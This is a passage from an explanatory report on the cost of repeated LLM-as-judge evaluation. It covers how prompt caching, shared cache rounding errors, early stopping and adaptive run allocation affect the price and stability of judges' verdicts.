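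Requests can reuse the cache only if they begin with exactly the same text, so an evaluator should put the long document first and anything that varies after it. The first run must process the document before the others can reuse the cache, so sending all five requests at once may lose some of the discount.

Swapping the order of two long texts, a common check on pairwise judges, changes the input almost from the start, so the model has to process the full input once for each order. In the example, four cached runs in the same order would cost $0.28, while two runs in each order would cost $0.46.

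Rewording the instructions costs little extra if they come after the document. The AI company Scale combines three judges that use different wordings of the same prompt, and reports that this at least halved the variance of its results. Averaging three independent runs of a single prompt would reduce run-to-run variance by two-thirds, so Scale's figure does not show that the rewording helped. But using different wordings can average out some sensitivity to the prompt, which repeating one prompt cannot do.

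Shortening the input can save more than caching, provided the extract contains the evidence the judge needs. At the example prices, five runs on a 9,000-token extract would cost about $0.12 without caching.

### Runs that share a cache

Caching the document lowers the price of repeated runs but may make averaging them less effective. When a server reads a document, rounding leaves small errors in the key-value cache, and these depend partly on how the server batched and split the work. If five runs reuse that cache, they all start with the same errors. The runs can still diverge while the judge writes, but averaging them will not remove any error in the score that comes from the shared cache.

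This is an inference from how caching works, and none of the averaging experiments tested it. It fits Khan and Kumar R's finding that recomputing individual tokens barely helped until they also rebuilt the cache. The effect should matter most when the judge runs at temperature zero and writes only a score, because most of the variation may then arise while the model reads the input. At temperature 1, sampling usually adds much more variation than rounding does, and each run draws its tokens independently.

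Caching can be good value even when cached runs share some error. If the errors of any two cached runs have a correlation of ρ, averaging five of them reduces error as much as averaging 5 / (1 + 4ρ) independent runs. In the $2 example, five cached runs cost as much as 1.5 uncached runs, so they reduce more error per dollar unless ρ exceeds about 0.6, assuming the uncached runs are fully independent.

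Shared caches could be a bigger problem when the aim is to measure how stable a judge is. Five cached runs might agree on a score that would have changed if the server had processed the document again. An evaluator could check for this by splitting the runs into groups that each share a cache, then comparing the flip rate within groups to the flip rate between them. Waiting for the cache to expire before each new group would make the server process the document again without changing the prompt.

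### Spending fewer runs

Most verdicts are stable, so giving every item the same number of runs wastes many runs. A simple alternative is to run the judge three times on each item, stop if all three verdicts agree, and otherwise continue to 11 runs.

Ayyagari's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard allow a rough estimate of how many runs the rule would save. Verdicts varied between runs on 12.5% of comparisons, and the flip rate on these corresponds to a judge that gives its more common verdict 72% of the time. Three runs would agree on about 40% of these comparisons. The rule would therefore use an average of 3.6 runs per comparison instead of 11. It would stop early on the less common verdict in fewer than 0.3% of all comparisons.

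For inputs of 100,000 tokens at the example prices, this would reduce the average cost from $2.26 to $0.74 without caching. With caching, it would fall only from $0.46 to $0.27, because every item still needs a first reading, which accounts for most of the cost.

Early stopping makes judges look steadier than they are, because some unstable items will happen to get the same result three times and be reported as unanimous. A separate random sample of items, each run a fixed number of times, would give an unbiased estimate of the flip rate.

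More sophisticated methods check after each run whether another is worthwhile. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes one from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough. In a test with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, it removed 57% to 97% of the runs across nine settings and led to the same overall conclusions. The method works for language model evaluations in general, and the savings for a particular judge depend on how often its verdicts vary.

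When the total number of runs is fixed, an evaluator can move runs from stable items to volatile ones. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (February 2026), Saha and colleagues tested a method that estimates each item's variance from initial runs, then gives each later run to the item whose average is least certain. They used 1,000 answers and two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano. They collected 30 scores for each answer on each of four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, then simulated further runs by drawing from those scores.

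The results only partly support the claim that this method halves the number of runs needed for the same worst-case error (the largest error on any item). With 50,000 runs, the method matched or beat equal allocation with 100,000 runs in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In the other four, its worst-case error was 6% to 22% higher. Even the smaller budget allows 50 runs per item, far more than most evaluators could afford for long documents.

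The best way to distribute runs also depends on what the scores are for. Lail and Markham gave more GPT-5.4 runs to answers on which GPT-5.4 mini's scores varied most. This reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 run, while eight runs of the mini model alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times that cost. Variation in an answer's scores was only a weak sign that the judge had chosen the wrong winner. An answer with variable scores may also be so far ahead or behind that more runs would not change the result. To find the best of several texts, it makes more sense to give extra runs to those competing closely for first place.

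An adaptive method can also fail if its statistical model does not fit the scores. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulated repeated runs of two judges that scored 100 answers from 1 to 5. For some answers, one judge's scores clustered at both ends of the scale. A flexible model that estimated the probability of each score separately performed better with adaptive allocation than with equal allocation. A model that did not allow for two clusters gave overconfident estimates, with uncertainty ranges that contained the true result only 13% to 23% of the time. Adaptive allocation made this worse by directing more runs to the answers that the model fit poorly.

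All of these methods need a limit on the number of runs, because a nearly even split in verdicts may never settle. If the judge's verdicts on a comparison are still split at that limit, an evaluator can record a tie or ask a person to decide.
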